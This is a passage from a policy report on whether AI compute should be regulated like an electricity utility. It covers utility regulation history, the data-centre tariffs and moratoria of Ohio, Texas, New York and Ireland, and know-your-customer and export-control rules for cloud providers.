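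The second method, prudence review, avoids that delay because the company builds first. Officials then ask whether its managers made reasonable decisions given what they knew at the time. These reviews became common in the 1980s, when many reactors cost several times their original estimates. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $5.5 billion on its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a state lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the company would probably recover only about $3.5 billion. A settlement paid the company for the electricity the plant produced, so the amount it finally recovered depended on how well the plant ran.

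Reviews like this give managers a reason to control costs, but they can also deter investors. The Department of Energy's *Prudence issues affecting the US Electric Utility Industry* concluded that refusals to let utilities recover their full costs had discouraged them from ordering large new coal or nuclear power stations. This is plausible, though the department was trying to help the nuclear industry at the time, and slower growth in demand would have reduced orders anyway.

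A prudence review would typically examine a decision like Amazon's to accept servers before it had the power to run them. Under the "used and useful" rule, Amazon would earn no return on the racks in its warehouse until they were connected. Lawyers might still be arguing in 2029 about what Amazon's managers knew about chip supplies in 2026.

### Did regulation lower electricity prices?

Until the 1960s most economists assumed that regulation lowered prices. In 1962 George Stigler and Claire Friedland tested this by comparing electricity prices in the early 1920s between states that had regulatory commissions and states that didn't. After allowing for incomes, fuel prices and other differences, they found that prices in regulated states were less than 5 percent lower, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Their paper persuaded many economists that commissions made little difference.

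The size of that result was a mistake. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who went back to the original data, explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that the study had coded regulated states as 10 instead of 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm. The corrected figures imply that regulation cut prices by about a quarter and raised output by more than half. But the corrected result is no more statistically reliable than the original, so the data are compatible with a large effect or with none. Peltzman adds that later research superseded these estimates.

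The later research that Peltzman describes was unfavourable to regulation. A 1972 survey by William Jordan found that regulation did little to restrain monopolies such as electricity companies, and that it usually raised prices and reduced output in industries where firms would otherwise have competed, such as transport. Stigler's explanation, published the year before, was that a regulated company gains or loses a great deal from each decision and can organise to influence it, while each customer has too little at stake to pay attention. This fits computing less well, because some customers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have billions of dollars at stake and would certainly pay attention. A university laboratory, like a household buying electricity, would still have too little at stake to do so.

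Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described a different problem, also in 1962. If a company's capital costs it 8 percent a year and the regulator lets it earn 10 percent, shareholders gain $20 million a year from every extra $1 billion the company invests. The company therefore has a reason to buy more equipment than it needs. Suppose engineers at the $4 billion cluster found a way to do the same work with a fifth fewer chips. An unregulated provider could rent out the spare chips, but a regulated one that left $800 million of chips out of its next cluster would give up $16 million a year in profit.

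Economists argued for decades about whether this happens in practice. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, studied the rate cases of all major American electricity and gas utilities over the past four decades. They estimate that commissions allowed shareholders a return one to five percentage points higher than investors would have required, and that each extra point led a utility to hold 3 to 4 percent more capital. As a result, customers paid on average about $7 billion a year more, with estimates from $3 billion to $11 billion depending on the assumptions.

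Most of that money came directly from the high returns, and the extra equipment added relatively little. The paper calls the overinvestment problem "largely second order" for consumers. Its explanation for the high returns is more worrying for anyone who wants to regulate compute. Utilities ask for a new rate case quickly when their cost of capital rises, and put it off when it falls. Commissions often lack the financial expertise to challenge them, and tend to approve suspiciously round rates of return. These problems arose with utilities that are mostly smaller than Amazon and whose equipment changes slowly.

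This evidence shows more about how regulation goes wrong than about how much it saves customers, and it doesn't show that they would have been better off with unregulated monopolies. A regulated return that is a few percentage points too high may still be much lower than what a company could earn if nobody limited its prices.

### Opening the power lines

In the 1990s the US government stopped treating electricity as one business. Power lines are a natural monopoly, meaning one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than two, because a second set of lines would mostly duplicate the first. Power stations are not a natural monopoly, because several companies can own them and sell into the same network if the owner of the lines allows it.

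The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which had replaced the Federal Power Commission, acted on this distinction in April 1996 with Order 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities*. The order required every utility with interstate power lines to publish terms on which others could use them, and to offer everyone the same minimum service. Utilities kept their lines and could still charge regulated prices for their use.

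Independent companies then built or bought many power stations, and their share of American generation grew from almost nothing in the early 1990s to nearly 40 percent by the late 2010s. Researchers have found little reliable evidence that households paid less. In California, wholesale prices rose so steeply during a shortage in 2000 and 2001 that Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt. Prices rose partly because some companies with market power withheld electricity.

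Ending the old bargain was also expensive. Utilities had built plants on the understanding that captive customers would pay for them, and now those customers could buy elsewhere. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *New Estimates of Nuclear Stranding* (1996) reported an estimate of $65.5 billion in stranded costs for nuclear plants alone if full competition began in 1997. FERC's Order 888 let utilities seek recovery of "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" stranded costs, partly from the wholesale customers who left. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Order 888, Between the Lines* (1996) described this provision as the order's most important feature for shareholders. A government that promised compute providers a return on their chips could face similar costs if it later withdrew that promise.

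A cluster of AI chips is more like a power station than a power line, because several companies can build clusters and sell to the same customers over the internet. The comparison with electricity therefore supports open access to any bottleneck more than it supports a regulated price for every chip. Some parts of a cloud may be bottlenecks, such as the connections a customer needs to use its stored data with another provider's chips. A regulator could set the price of those connections without having to decide what a chip is worth.

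### Does compute meet the conditions?

The electricity bargain works best when the business is a natural monopoly, its technology is stable, demand is predictable, and customers are captive.

Nie and colleagues argue that the cloud has the high entry barriers and economies of scale typical of utilities, and note that a single large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They are right about the cost, and if anything understate it, but high entry costs alone do not make a natural monopoly. Three large companies and many smaller ones sell computing power, and SpaceX has recently joined them. Giving a provider a protected territory would create a monopoly where none exists now.

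Public Utilities Fortnightly's *The AI Boom and Regulatory Compact Limits* (2026) cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that people will one day buy intelligence by the meter, like electricity. If he is right, computing may become as essential as electricity. That would strengthen the case for universal access, but not necessarily for price regulation, since food is also essential and most governments let competing shops set its price.

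Chip technology isn't stable either, which is why the choice between five and 20 years matters so much. Buildings and power connections change much more slowly. Demand for compute is hard to predict, as the sudden fall in multi-year rents in November 2026 showed. Electricity demand was also less predictable than regulators believed, as the nuclear cancellations showed, but those errors built up over a decade, so a commission had time to hold hearings.

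Compute comes closest to meeting the fourth condition. Few cloud customers change provider, and a company that has built its systems around one provider's databases may have little choice but to accept a price increase. Customers who only rent AI chips are usually freer to switch, especially on short-notice contracts like Anthropic's with SpaceX. The case for price control is therefore stronger for older cloud services than for AI computing, although a start-up that has written its software for Amazon's Trainium chips is somewhere in between.

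On its own, a price cap below the market price would attract more customers than a provider could serve during a shortage, and officials would then have to decide who came first. *Hope* suggests that they would need explicit authority to set those priorities. The Court said that the Federal Power Commission's power to set reasonable prices didn't allow it to design prices to discourage industrial use of gas. A compute regulator with the same powers couldn't set higher prices for advertising companies to leave capacity for hospitals.

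Raghu Madabushi, an investor at the venture arm of the power company National Grid, likes the comparison with utilities but advises against copying the model. In *The case for AI as a public utility*, a sponsored article in Latitude Media, he warns that heavy regulation could slow a fast-changing industry and shut out smaller companies. The second risk seems more serious, because certificates have protected established firms. Slower construction would have benefits as well as drawbacks, depending on how many of the planned data centres turn out to be useful.

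### Notice without a veto

Governments could collect much of the same information without taking over the decisions. They could require a provider planning a project above a certain size, such as $1 billion or 100 megawatts, to tell a public body where it would build, when it expected power, how many accelerators it would install and what share of the capacity one customer had reserved. The provider wouldn't need permission to go ahead. The public body could keep individual plans confidential and publish only totals, so that competitors couldn't use the reports to coordinate.

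This would help with a problem that no single company can solve. If five providers each expect to win the same AI laboratory's business, each forecast may be reasonable, but their total is much too high. Only somebody who sees all five plans can notice the error. Lenders to specialised AI clouds would probably find the totals useful, and so would universities deciding whether to wait for prices to fall.

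Better information wouldn't guarantee better forecasts. American utilities had been submitting peak demand forecasts to their regional reliability councils since the late 1960s, and they still ordered far more reactors than they finished. The reports showed the forecasts falling year after year, but a company that has already spent half a billion dollars on a plant may be reluctant to accept the lower forecasts.

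American states have begun to consider reporting rules, though mainly for energy and water. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes California's AB 1577, introduced in January 2026, which would have the state's energy commission set up a process for data centre owners. Other proposals go well beyond reporting. S&P Global describes two state senate bills that would block most approvals for new data centres until April 2027. Such a pause controls investment regardless of each project's purpose, so it would stop a university's cluster as well as a social network's.

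Regulators could also use the revenue formula as a yardstick instead of a price cap. If providers reported their costs and negotiated prices in confidence, an official could compare the revenue a cluster needed, say about $2.57 an hour, with the $6 its customers were paying. Such a gap might only reflect a chip shortage, and it would encourage others to build. If it lasted for years while the provider had idle machines, a competition authority would have good reason to investigate. The calculation would require an honest figure for the life of the chips, and the regulator could ask the provider to use the one in the accounts it already shows its shareholders.

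## How do electricity regulators shape the building of data centres?

A company that wants 100 megawatts from the grid has to tell the local utility where it will build, how much power it needs and when. The utility may need a new substation or transmission line to supply it, and the region may need new power stations. In the United States, public officials decide who pays for this infrastructure, which has to be paid for even if the data centre never opens. Electricity regulators are therefore the public bodies closest to investment decisions about compute, although legislatures created them for other reasons.

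State utility commissions influence data centres indirectly, by regulating the monopoly companies that supply their electricity, according to *The Hidden Regulators* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. CSMaP interviewed commissioners and staff in 12 states, and lists five kinds of authority that commissions have over data centres: making rules, setting prices, issuing permits, planning and advising. Commission hearings are often open to the public, but CSMaP complains that clunky websites and obscure case names make them hard for people who work on AI policy to find.

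### Who approves what

If AWS wants to build a data centre in Ohio, the town or county decides whether the land may be used for one and how much noise it may make. The state commission decides what the utility may charge and what it may demand before connecting the site. FERC, the federal energy regulator, oversees interstate power lines and the wholesale market in which power stations sell electricity. It does much of this through regional grid operators such as PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia.

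In December 2025 FERC confirmed this division of authority in an order about data centres built beside power stations. It kept jurisdiction over generator connections and wholesale markets but left retail sales and local distribution lines to the states, according to JD Supra's *FERC’s PJM Co-Location Order*. FERC therefore can't overrule a town that rejects a project, even one FERC wants built quickly.

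### AEP Ohio's tariff, clause by clause

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, temporarily stopped accepting new data centres because it couldn't meet the demand. Fifty customers had asked for a total of 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak use, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. In July 2025 the state commission ordered the company to write a large-load tariff, a published set of terms for very large users. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) says the order adopted a settlement between the utility, the commission's staff, the state office that represents household customers, and other parties.

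The tariff covers new data centres and expansions above 25 megawatts, and mobile data centres above 1 megawatt. JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* notes that existing sites are exempt for now. The tariff has four main clauses.

The first is a minimum payment. Large users pay a monthly "demand charge" for the capacity of the lines that serve them, separate from what they pay for electricity. Under the tariff, a data centre pays for at least 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, or of its highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months, even if it uses less. The old minimum was 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys.

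The second clause sets the length of the contract. A data centre has up to four years to reach its full demand and must then stay in the contract for at least eight more. During the first four years, its payments are based on 50, 65, 80 and then 90 percent of the capacity it reserved, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

Third, a company must put up more collateral unless it has both credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and cash worth more than ten times the amount required. A financial sponsor can provide the collateral instead, but only if it also signs the contract, according to Utility Dive.

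The last clause sets an exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments. According to Data Center Frontier, a data centre must wait eight years before it can leave by either paying the fee or giving three years' notice.

To see what these clauses cost, suppose a data centre has finished building up, has reserved 100 megawatts and never uses more than 50. The demand charge, invented for this example, is $10 per kilowatt per month.

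| Rule | Monthly demand charge at full use | Monthly demand charge at half use | Charge per kilowatt used, at half use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $10 |
| 65% minimum (old terms) | $1,000,000 | $650,000 | $13 |
| 85% minimum (new tariff) | $1,000,000 | $850,000 | $17 |

The half-empty data centre owes $10.2 million a year under the new tariff, $2.4 million more than under the old one. Its exit fee would be $30.6 million. Paying the fee would save it $10.2 million if it had four years left on its contract, but with two years left it would be cheaper to keep paying the monthly minimum.

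These amounts are small for a company that has already bought its chips. The $4 billion cluster from earlier sections might need 150 megawatts. If it used only half of that, it would pay about $6.3 million a year for unused lines, while its chips lost $800 million a year in value. But a property developer with an option on land and no tenant would have to promise more than $80 million for the last eight years of a 100-megawatt contract. The tariff is therefore much better at discouraging speculation than at changing what Amazon or Google builds.

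The collateral clause also affects competition between providers. The largest technology companies have excellent credit, but a specialised AI cloud company with heavy debts usually doesn't, so it has to tie up money that its bigger rivals can spend on chips. The requirement is reasonable because the smaller company is more likely to go bankrupt and leave other customers with the bill. But a rule to protect households can also make the compute market more concentrated.

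### What happened to 30 gigawatts

When the tariff took effect, developers asked for formal studies of 13,023 megawatts at 36 sites. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original total, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. That is still more than half of the 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts that AEP Ohio's customers together have used at peak times in recent years.

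AEP Ohio says the tariff removed speculative projects, "as the tariff was designed to do", in a statement quoted in Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren’t buying it*. Many of the projects probably were speculative, because asking for power had cost little and a developer looking for the quickest connection could ask several utilities at once for a single data centre. But the totals would also have dropped if real projects had moved to Indiana, so they can't show how many of the lost projects were speculative. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Ohio, warns in *Undermining Ohio’s Competitive Edge* (2026) that the tariff will drive investment to other states.

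The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members share the cost of the grid, made the opposite complaint in early February, saying that AEP Ohio's forecast of 13 gigawatts was still at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Within days the utility reported signed contracts well below even the manufacturers' figure. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the dispute over the utility's projections is now going to the state's supreme court.

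Forecasts matter to other customers because the tariff protects them from only part of the cost. AEP Ohio delivers electricity but doesn't generate it. PJM holds auctions to make sure there are enough power stations, and customers across the region pay the resulting price. If a forecast is too high, PJM buys more capacity than it needs, and households as far away as New Jersey help pay for it. The tariff's minimum payments don't compensate them, because those payments only cover power lines in Ohio. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold an emergency auction in which data centres would sign 15-year contracts to pay for $15 billion of new power stations, according to WilmerHale's *State Regulation Of Data Centers* (2026).

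### Who loses power first in Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's authority, so state law plays a larger role there. Texas's Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, applies to new users of 75 megawatts or more, whatever their industry. They must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and disclose whether they are asking for similar service elsewhere in Texas. The disclosure rule directly addresses double counting, which Ohio tried to discourage through financial obligations.

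The law also sets out who loses power first. In February 2021, a winter storm cut off electricity to more than four million Texas homes, and hundreds of people died. Under SB 6, large users that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. Before that point, the operator can order them to reduce their use or switch to their own backup generators. According to WilmerHale, the law also allows payments to large users that win a competition to provide reductions.

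Cutting power to a data centre is much less dangerous than cutting power to a street of heated homes, especially if the data centre has generators or is running model training that can be delayed. But the grid operator specifies only how many megawatts to cut and doesn't know whose work is running on the machines. If backup power covers only half the site, the provider decides which customers stay online, and SB 6 sets no order of priority.

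### FERC's unfinished rules

In October 2025 the US Energy Department told FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users faster, and asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over those connections, according to the law firm White & Case. On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing terms or propose new ones, rather than writing national rules itself. It listed five subjects: quicker studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, on-site power, new services for users who can reduce their demand, and joint studies of data centres and the power stations near them.

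These orders did not themselves change any tariff (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the commission would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them: "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (quoted in Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

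In its first large attempt, PJM sought the power to cut supply to data centres that hadn't brought matching new power stations with them. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). FERC also denied a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, who wanted large users to wait in a queue until the region had enough power stations and lines for them, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*.

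On 16 November the major grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed studying requests from large users and power stations together in a single one-year review. Others proposed terms for flexible users, rules for customers that bring their own generation, and clearer information about costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods says FERC has kept its national rulemaking open. So as of early December 2026 there is no national rule on connecting data centres. FERC's stated aim is to connect them sooner.

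### States that want to stop building

By July 2026, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict new data centres, though most of the limits in force were local, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In Maryland, Frederick County imposed a six-month moratorium in 2025, and Baltimore County began a pause in early 2026 that ends by 2027. Maine's legislature approved a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

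New York was the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that stops the state's environment department from issuing permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more until officials have reviewed their likely effects, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York’s First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*. In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of large projects were waiting to connect to the state's grid, more than 8 gigawatts of which had joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

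The order is narrower than a bill that New York's legislature had passed in June, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* says the bill defines a data centre as any site with a peak demand of 1 megawatt or more, with a separate category for large ones, and amends the state's energy, utility and labour laws. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was still on its way to the governor at the start of December.

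Virginia has more than 680 data centres in operation or planned. In October 2026, Senator Russet Perry released a draft bill, SB843, which legislators will debate from January. From July 2027 to July 2030, it would forbid local governments to approve any data centre that needs a rezoning, a special permit or a site plan. State agencies couldn't approve grid connections or on-site generation for data centres either, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026). Perry says the state shouldn't approve new sites "when we can't even manage the ones already built". Governor Abigail Spanberger prefers a milder plan that would end automatic local approval for data centres above 25 megawatts, Krishnan (2026) reports in *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*.

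A pause gives officials time to plan transmission lines and decide who should pay for them. But three years is a long time in this industry, and customers can reach a data centre in Ohio about as easily as one in Virginia. Unless many states act together, a moratorium will mostly move construction elsewhere. Size thresholds also leave gaps. In Orangetown, New York, the company DataBank wants to add 15 megawatts to a site that would stay below 50 megawatts in total, so the governor's order doesn't apply. The town's planning board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review anyway, the Rockland County Business Journal reports. The board therefore affected the project more than the state's moratorium did, although it has no authority over electricity.

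### Ireland's conditions for connecting

Data centres used about 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, a far larger share than in the United States. In 2021 the national regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid companies to judge data centres' applications to connect by location, on-site generation and ability to reduce demand when power was short. In practice, this stopped most new connections around Dublin, where the grid was most crowded.

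The regulator replaced this policy in December 2025. A new data centre must now provide generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can match its requested demand, and must make them available to the electricity market. It must also meet 80 percent of its yearly use with power from new renewable projects in Ireland, though it has several years to reach that level. The old policy was close to a ban, but companies that can afford to meet these expensive requirements can now build again.

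Ireland can set such terms more easily because one national regulator covers the whole country. When PJM tried to link a data centre's supply to new power stations, FERC objected partly because the states had authority over the matter. The Irish rules may also favour the largest companies, for much the same reason as Ohio's collateral clause, and they do not cover who will use the computers.

### Generators behind the fence

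A data centre with its own power station depends less on the utility and may avoid much of the oversight of the utility's regulator. An air pollution official had the most immediate power over the developer xAI's first Memphis data centre, one of the world's largest AI clusters. xAI ran gas turbines beside the site while it waited for more power from the grid. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there in the spring of 2025, and in July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15.

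Few companies want to do without the grid, because turbines break down and spare ones are expensive. This gives regulators some leverage, but it also creates a way to avoid grid charges. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts and generates 90 on site. If the grid operator bills it only for the 10-megawatt difference, it pays $100,000 a month at the rate in the earlier example, instead of $1 million. When its turbines fail, it still needs 100 megawatts from lines that other people have paid for. FERC found that PJM's rules on this kind of subtraction let large users shift costs to others, and ordered PJM to change them, according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026).

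The same order gives data centres a reason to cooperate, because a site with its own generation can connect sooner if it accepts service that the grid operator may interrupt, as Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* explains. This will appeal to companies whose chips would otherwise sit unused. It offers nothing to a company that stays off the grid completely. A state that wanted to control such a project would need a law like Virginia's bill, which explicitly covers on-site power.

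### Do special terms discriminate?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement and proposed another, which the commission rejected. The Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) says the companies' version would have moved more of the cost onto household bills, though that office had signed the settlement the companies opposed. The industry also disputes that it raises other people's bills. WilmerHale cites an industry-funded analysis that found large data centres may cover the full cost of serving them and could lower prices.

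That can happen when a utility has spare lines, because a large new customer then shares the cost of existing equipment. It is less likely when the utility has to build for the newcomer. Costs also matter when American courts review special terms. According to WilmerHale, courts usually accept different prices for different classes of customer if there is a rational basis for them, and would probably uphold terms that reflect the cost of service. A surcharge with no clear link to costs would be much easier to challenge.

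On this test, the companies have a reasonable complaint about Ohio's tariff, though it may not succeed. A steelworks that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 leaves as much power-line capacity idle as a data centre that does the same, but the tariff doesn't apply to it. The commission can answer that the requests for 30 gigawatts came from data centres, not steelworks. Texas avoided most of the argument by applying its rules to every new user above 75 megawatts.

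### Can a regulator ask what the computers are for?

Electricity regulators sometimes treat customers differently because of what they use their computers for. In 2018 a public utility district in Grant County, Washington, set a higher price for "evolving industries", which in practice meant cryptocurrency miners. The miners sued, but the federal courts sided with the district, which had argued that the industry's exposure to sudden collapse made it a riskier customer. AEP Ohio's first proposal also set a higher minimum payment, 95 percent, for mobile data centres, according to S&P Global. Both rules were based on the risk that the customer would leave, not on the value of its work.

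A commission that wanted to judge the work a data centre does would have much less legal support. The *Hope* decision on gas prices would count against it, and so would *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a duty to regulate in the "public interest" didn't allow the federal commission to pursue the general welfare. The Court read the phrase in light of the energy laws' purpose, which was mainly to secure plentiful supplies at reasonable prices. State commissions work under their own statutes, some of which are broader, but a state commission that gave a cancer laboratory cheaper power than an advertising company would still have to explain how that related to the cost of electricity.

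Legislatures have more freedom. In 2022 New York singled out one type of computation when it imposed a two-year moratorium on new air permits for fossil-fuel power stations that supplied an energy-intensive kind of cryptocurrency mining. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed that large projects "without exceptional job creation or other benefits" should pay more of the cost of connecting or generate their own power. The legislature could define "other benefits" to include computing time for universities. But the law firm WilmerHale thinks that a state ban on foreign-controlled data centres, which Florida has considered, might intrude on the federal government's control of foreign relations. It also mentions a more creative argument, that a ban on data centres restricts the speech that passes through them.

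A legislature could probably tell its utility commission to connect a data centre sooner if the owner reserved some machines for hospitals and universities. The commission would then have to check that the owner kept the promise, and it would need more than its usual meter data, which show how much power a data centre draws but not who uses the machines or for what.

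## Should providers have to identify customers and report what they run?

A company that runs a data centre knows who rents its machines, how many chips each customer has and how busy those chips are. Governments have considered several ways of making providers use this knowledge to keep large amounts of computing power away from hostile states and criminals. The basic tool is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a business to verify who its customers are and keep records of them, as banks have had to do for decades.

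Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) set out a detailed plan in *Governing Through the Cloud* for providers to act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. These duties would apply only to customers with enough computing power to develop or run the most advanced models, so nearly all of a cloud company's customers would be unaffected.

### What a provider can see

| Role | What the provider does | What it can observe without reading customers' code or data | What it cannot tell |
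|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards the buildings, machines and network | Who enters the building, and which accounts use the machines | Whether the customer protects its own software and passwords |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and their use | Names, payments, internet addresses, chips rented and hours used | What the customer did with those hours |
| Verifier | Checks identities, the type of work and the amount of computing | Power use, chip activity and traffic between machines | What data a model learned from, what it can do and what it is for |
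| Enforcer | Slows, suspends or ends a customer's access | Which machines the customer is using | Which model is running on them, and whether it is dangerous |

Large providers already do much of the security work because their customers expect it. Heim and colleagues think the usual protection is good enough against opportunistic attackers but not against hackers working for a government. They suggest the law could set a higher standard for clusters that hold the most advanced models, as American law already does for data centres that hold medical or defence data.

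Record keeping would also change little, since providers need most of the information for billing. After a cyberattack, investigators could use the records to find out who had rented the machines. Often the provider would keep the records and hand them over only under a warrant or other legal requirement. Governments could also collect anonymous totals, which would show how much computing goes to universities and how much to a few large laboratories.

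A provider can roughly estimate from billing records how much computing a customer could have done, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the number of seconds. Nvidia's H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second. At 34 percent of that speed, about 38,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, the size of training run at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. (Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 for the same utilisation, which seems too high.) But the estimate doesn't show whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered questions from the public.

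Measurements of power use and network traffic can help a provider tell what kind of job a customer is running. In one experiment, software trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs identified which of ten types of AI model was running with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real customers' jobs would vary more than those in the experiment, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which are training runs that it must report, and its software is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds. The software would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six reports would be wrong. A sensible provider would therefore ask the customer for an explanation before reporting a job to the government.

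Measurements of this kind do not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon. "Confidential computing" uses special hardware to keep a customer's work secret even from the provider. It might one day let a customer prove a single fact, such as which safety test it ran, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

It is technically easy for a provider to cut off a customer but harder to decide when to do so. Heim and colleagues would leave it to governments to write formal rules on who may use computing at a given scale.

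### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed making some of these duties compulsory. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covered every American company that sells infrastructure as a service (IaaS), whatever its size, and included free trials.

A provider would first have had to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were American. A beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or has substantial control over it. If they were all American, the rule would have required nothing more. Otherwise, the provider would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses and telephone numbers before opening the account, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have had to record the IP addresses from which the customer logged in, and keep its records for at least two years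 after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Foreign resellers, which rent capacity from an American provider and rent it out again, would have had to make the same checks. The American provider would have been responsible for making sure they did, although it might know little about a reseller's customers.

The proposal also required providers to tell the Commerce Department when they knew a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers didn't have to search for such models, but they couldn't safely ignore obvious signs, because the proposal took its definition of "knowledge" from export law, which includes being aware that something is highly probable.

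Finally, the department could order providers to restrict or refuse accounts from a particular foreign person or a whole country. Heim and colleagues point out that this power required a pattern of malicious use of American cloud services. Officials couldn't have used it to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse the model later.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks and the power to restrict customers, and President Biden's order of October 2023 added the reports on training and the duties of foreign resellers. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The 2021 order remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still have finished the identity rules, but it had not done so by March 2025, and no final version seems to have appeared since. American providers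 therefore have no general duty to identify who rents their machines, though sanctions law forbids them to serve certain customers.

### Renting what you cannot buy

American policy has since treated customer checks mainly as a way to enforce export controls on chips. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains why a Chinese company that can't legally buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, doesn't count a cloud service as an export.

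The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau require licences for using controlled chips remotely. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, officials would first have to determine that the use might seriously endanger American security or foreign policy. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. A Republican and a Democratic senator had introduced their own version in December 2025, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

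The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. The campaign group FDD Action still described the bill as pending in late June in its endorsement, *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it doesn't appear to have become law since. Also in June, two House members proposed a milder Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

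The Commerce Department has meanwhile used its existing power over chips to make buyers check who uses them. Its January 2026 policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to have "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures that stop banned users from accessing the chips remotely.

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Data centres and chip exporters must therefore investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The rule exempts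 commercial recommendation systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the licence duty begins above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure used in export law), or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

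The rule covers chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. It doesn't seem to apply when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would let the bureau control such rentals too.

### Why American customers escape the checks

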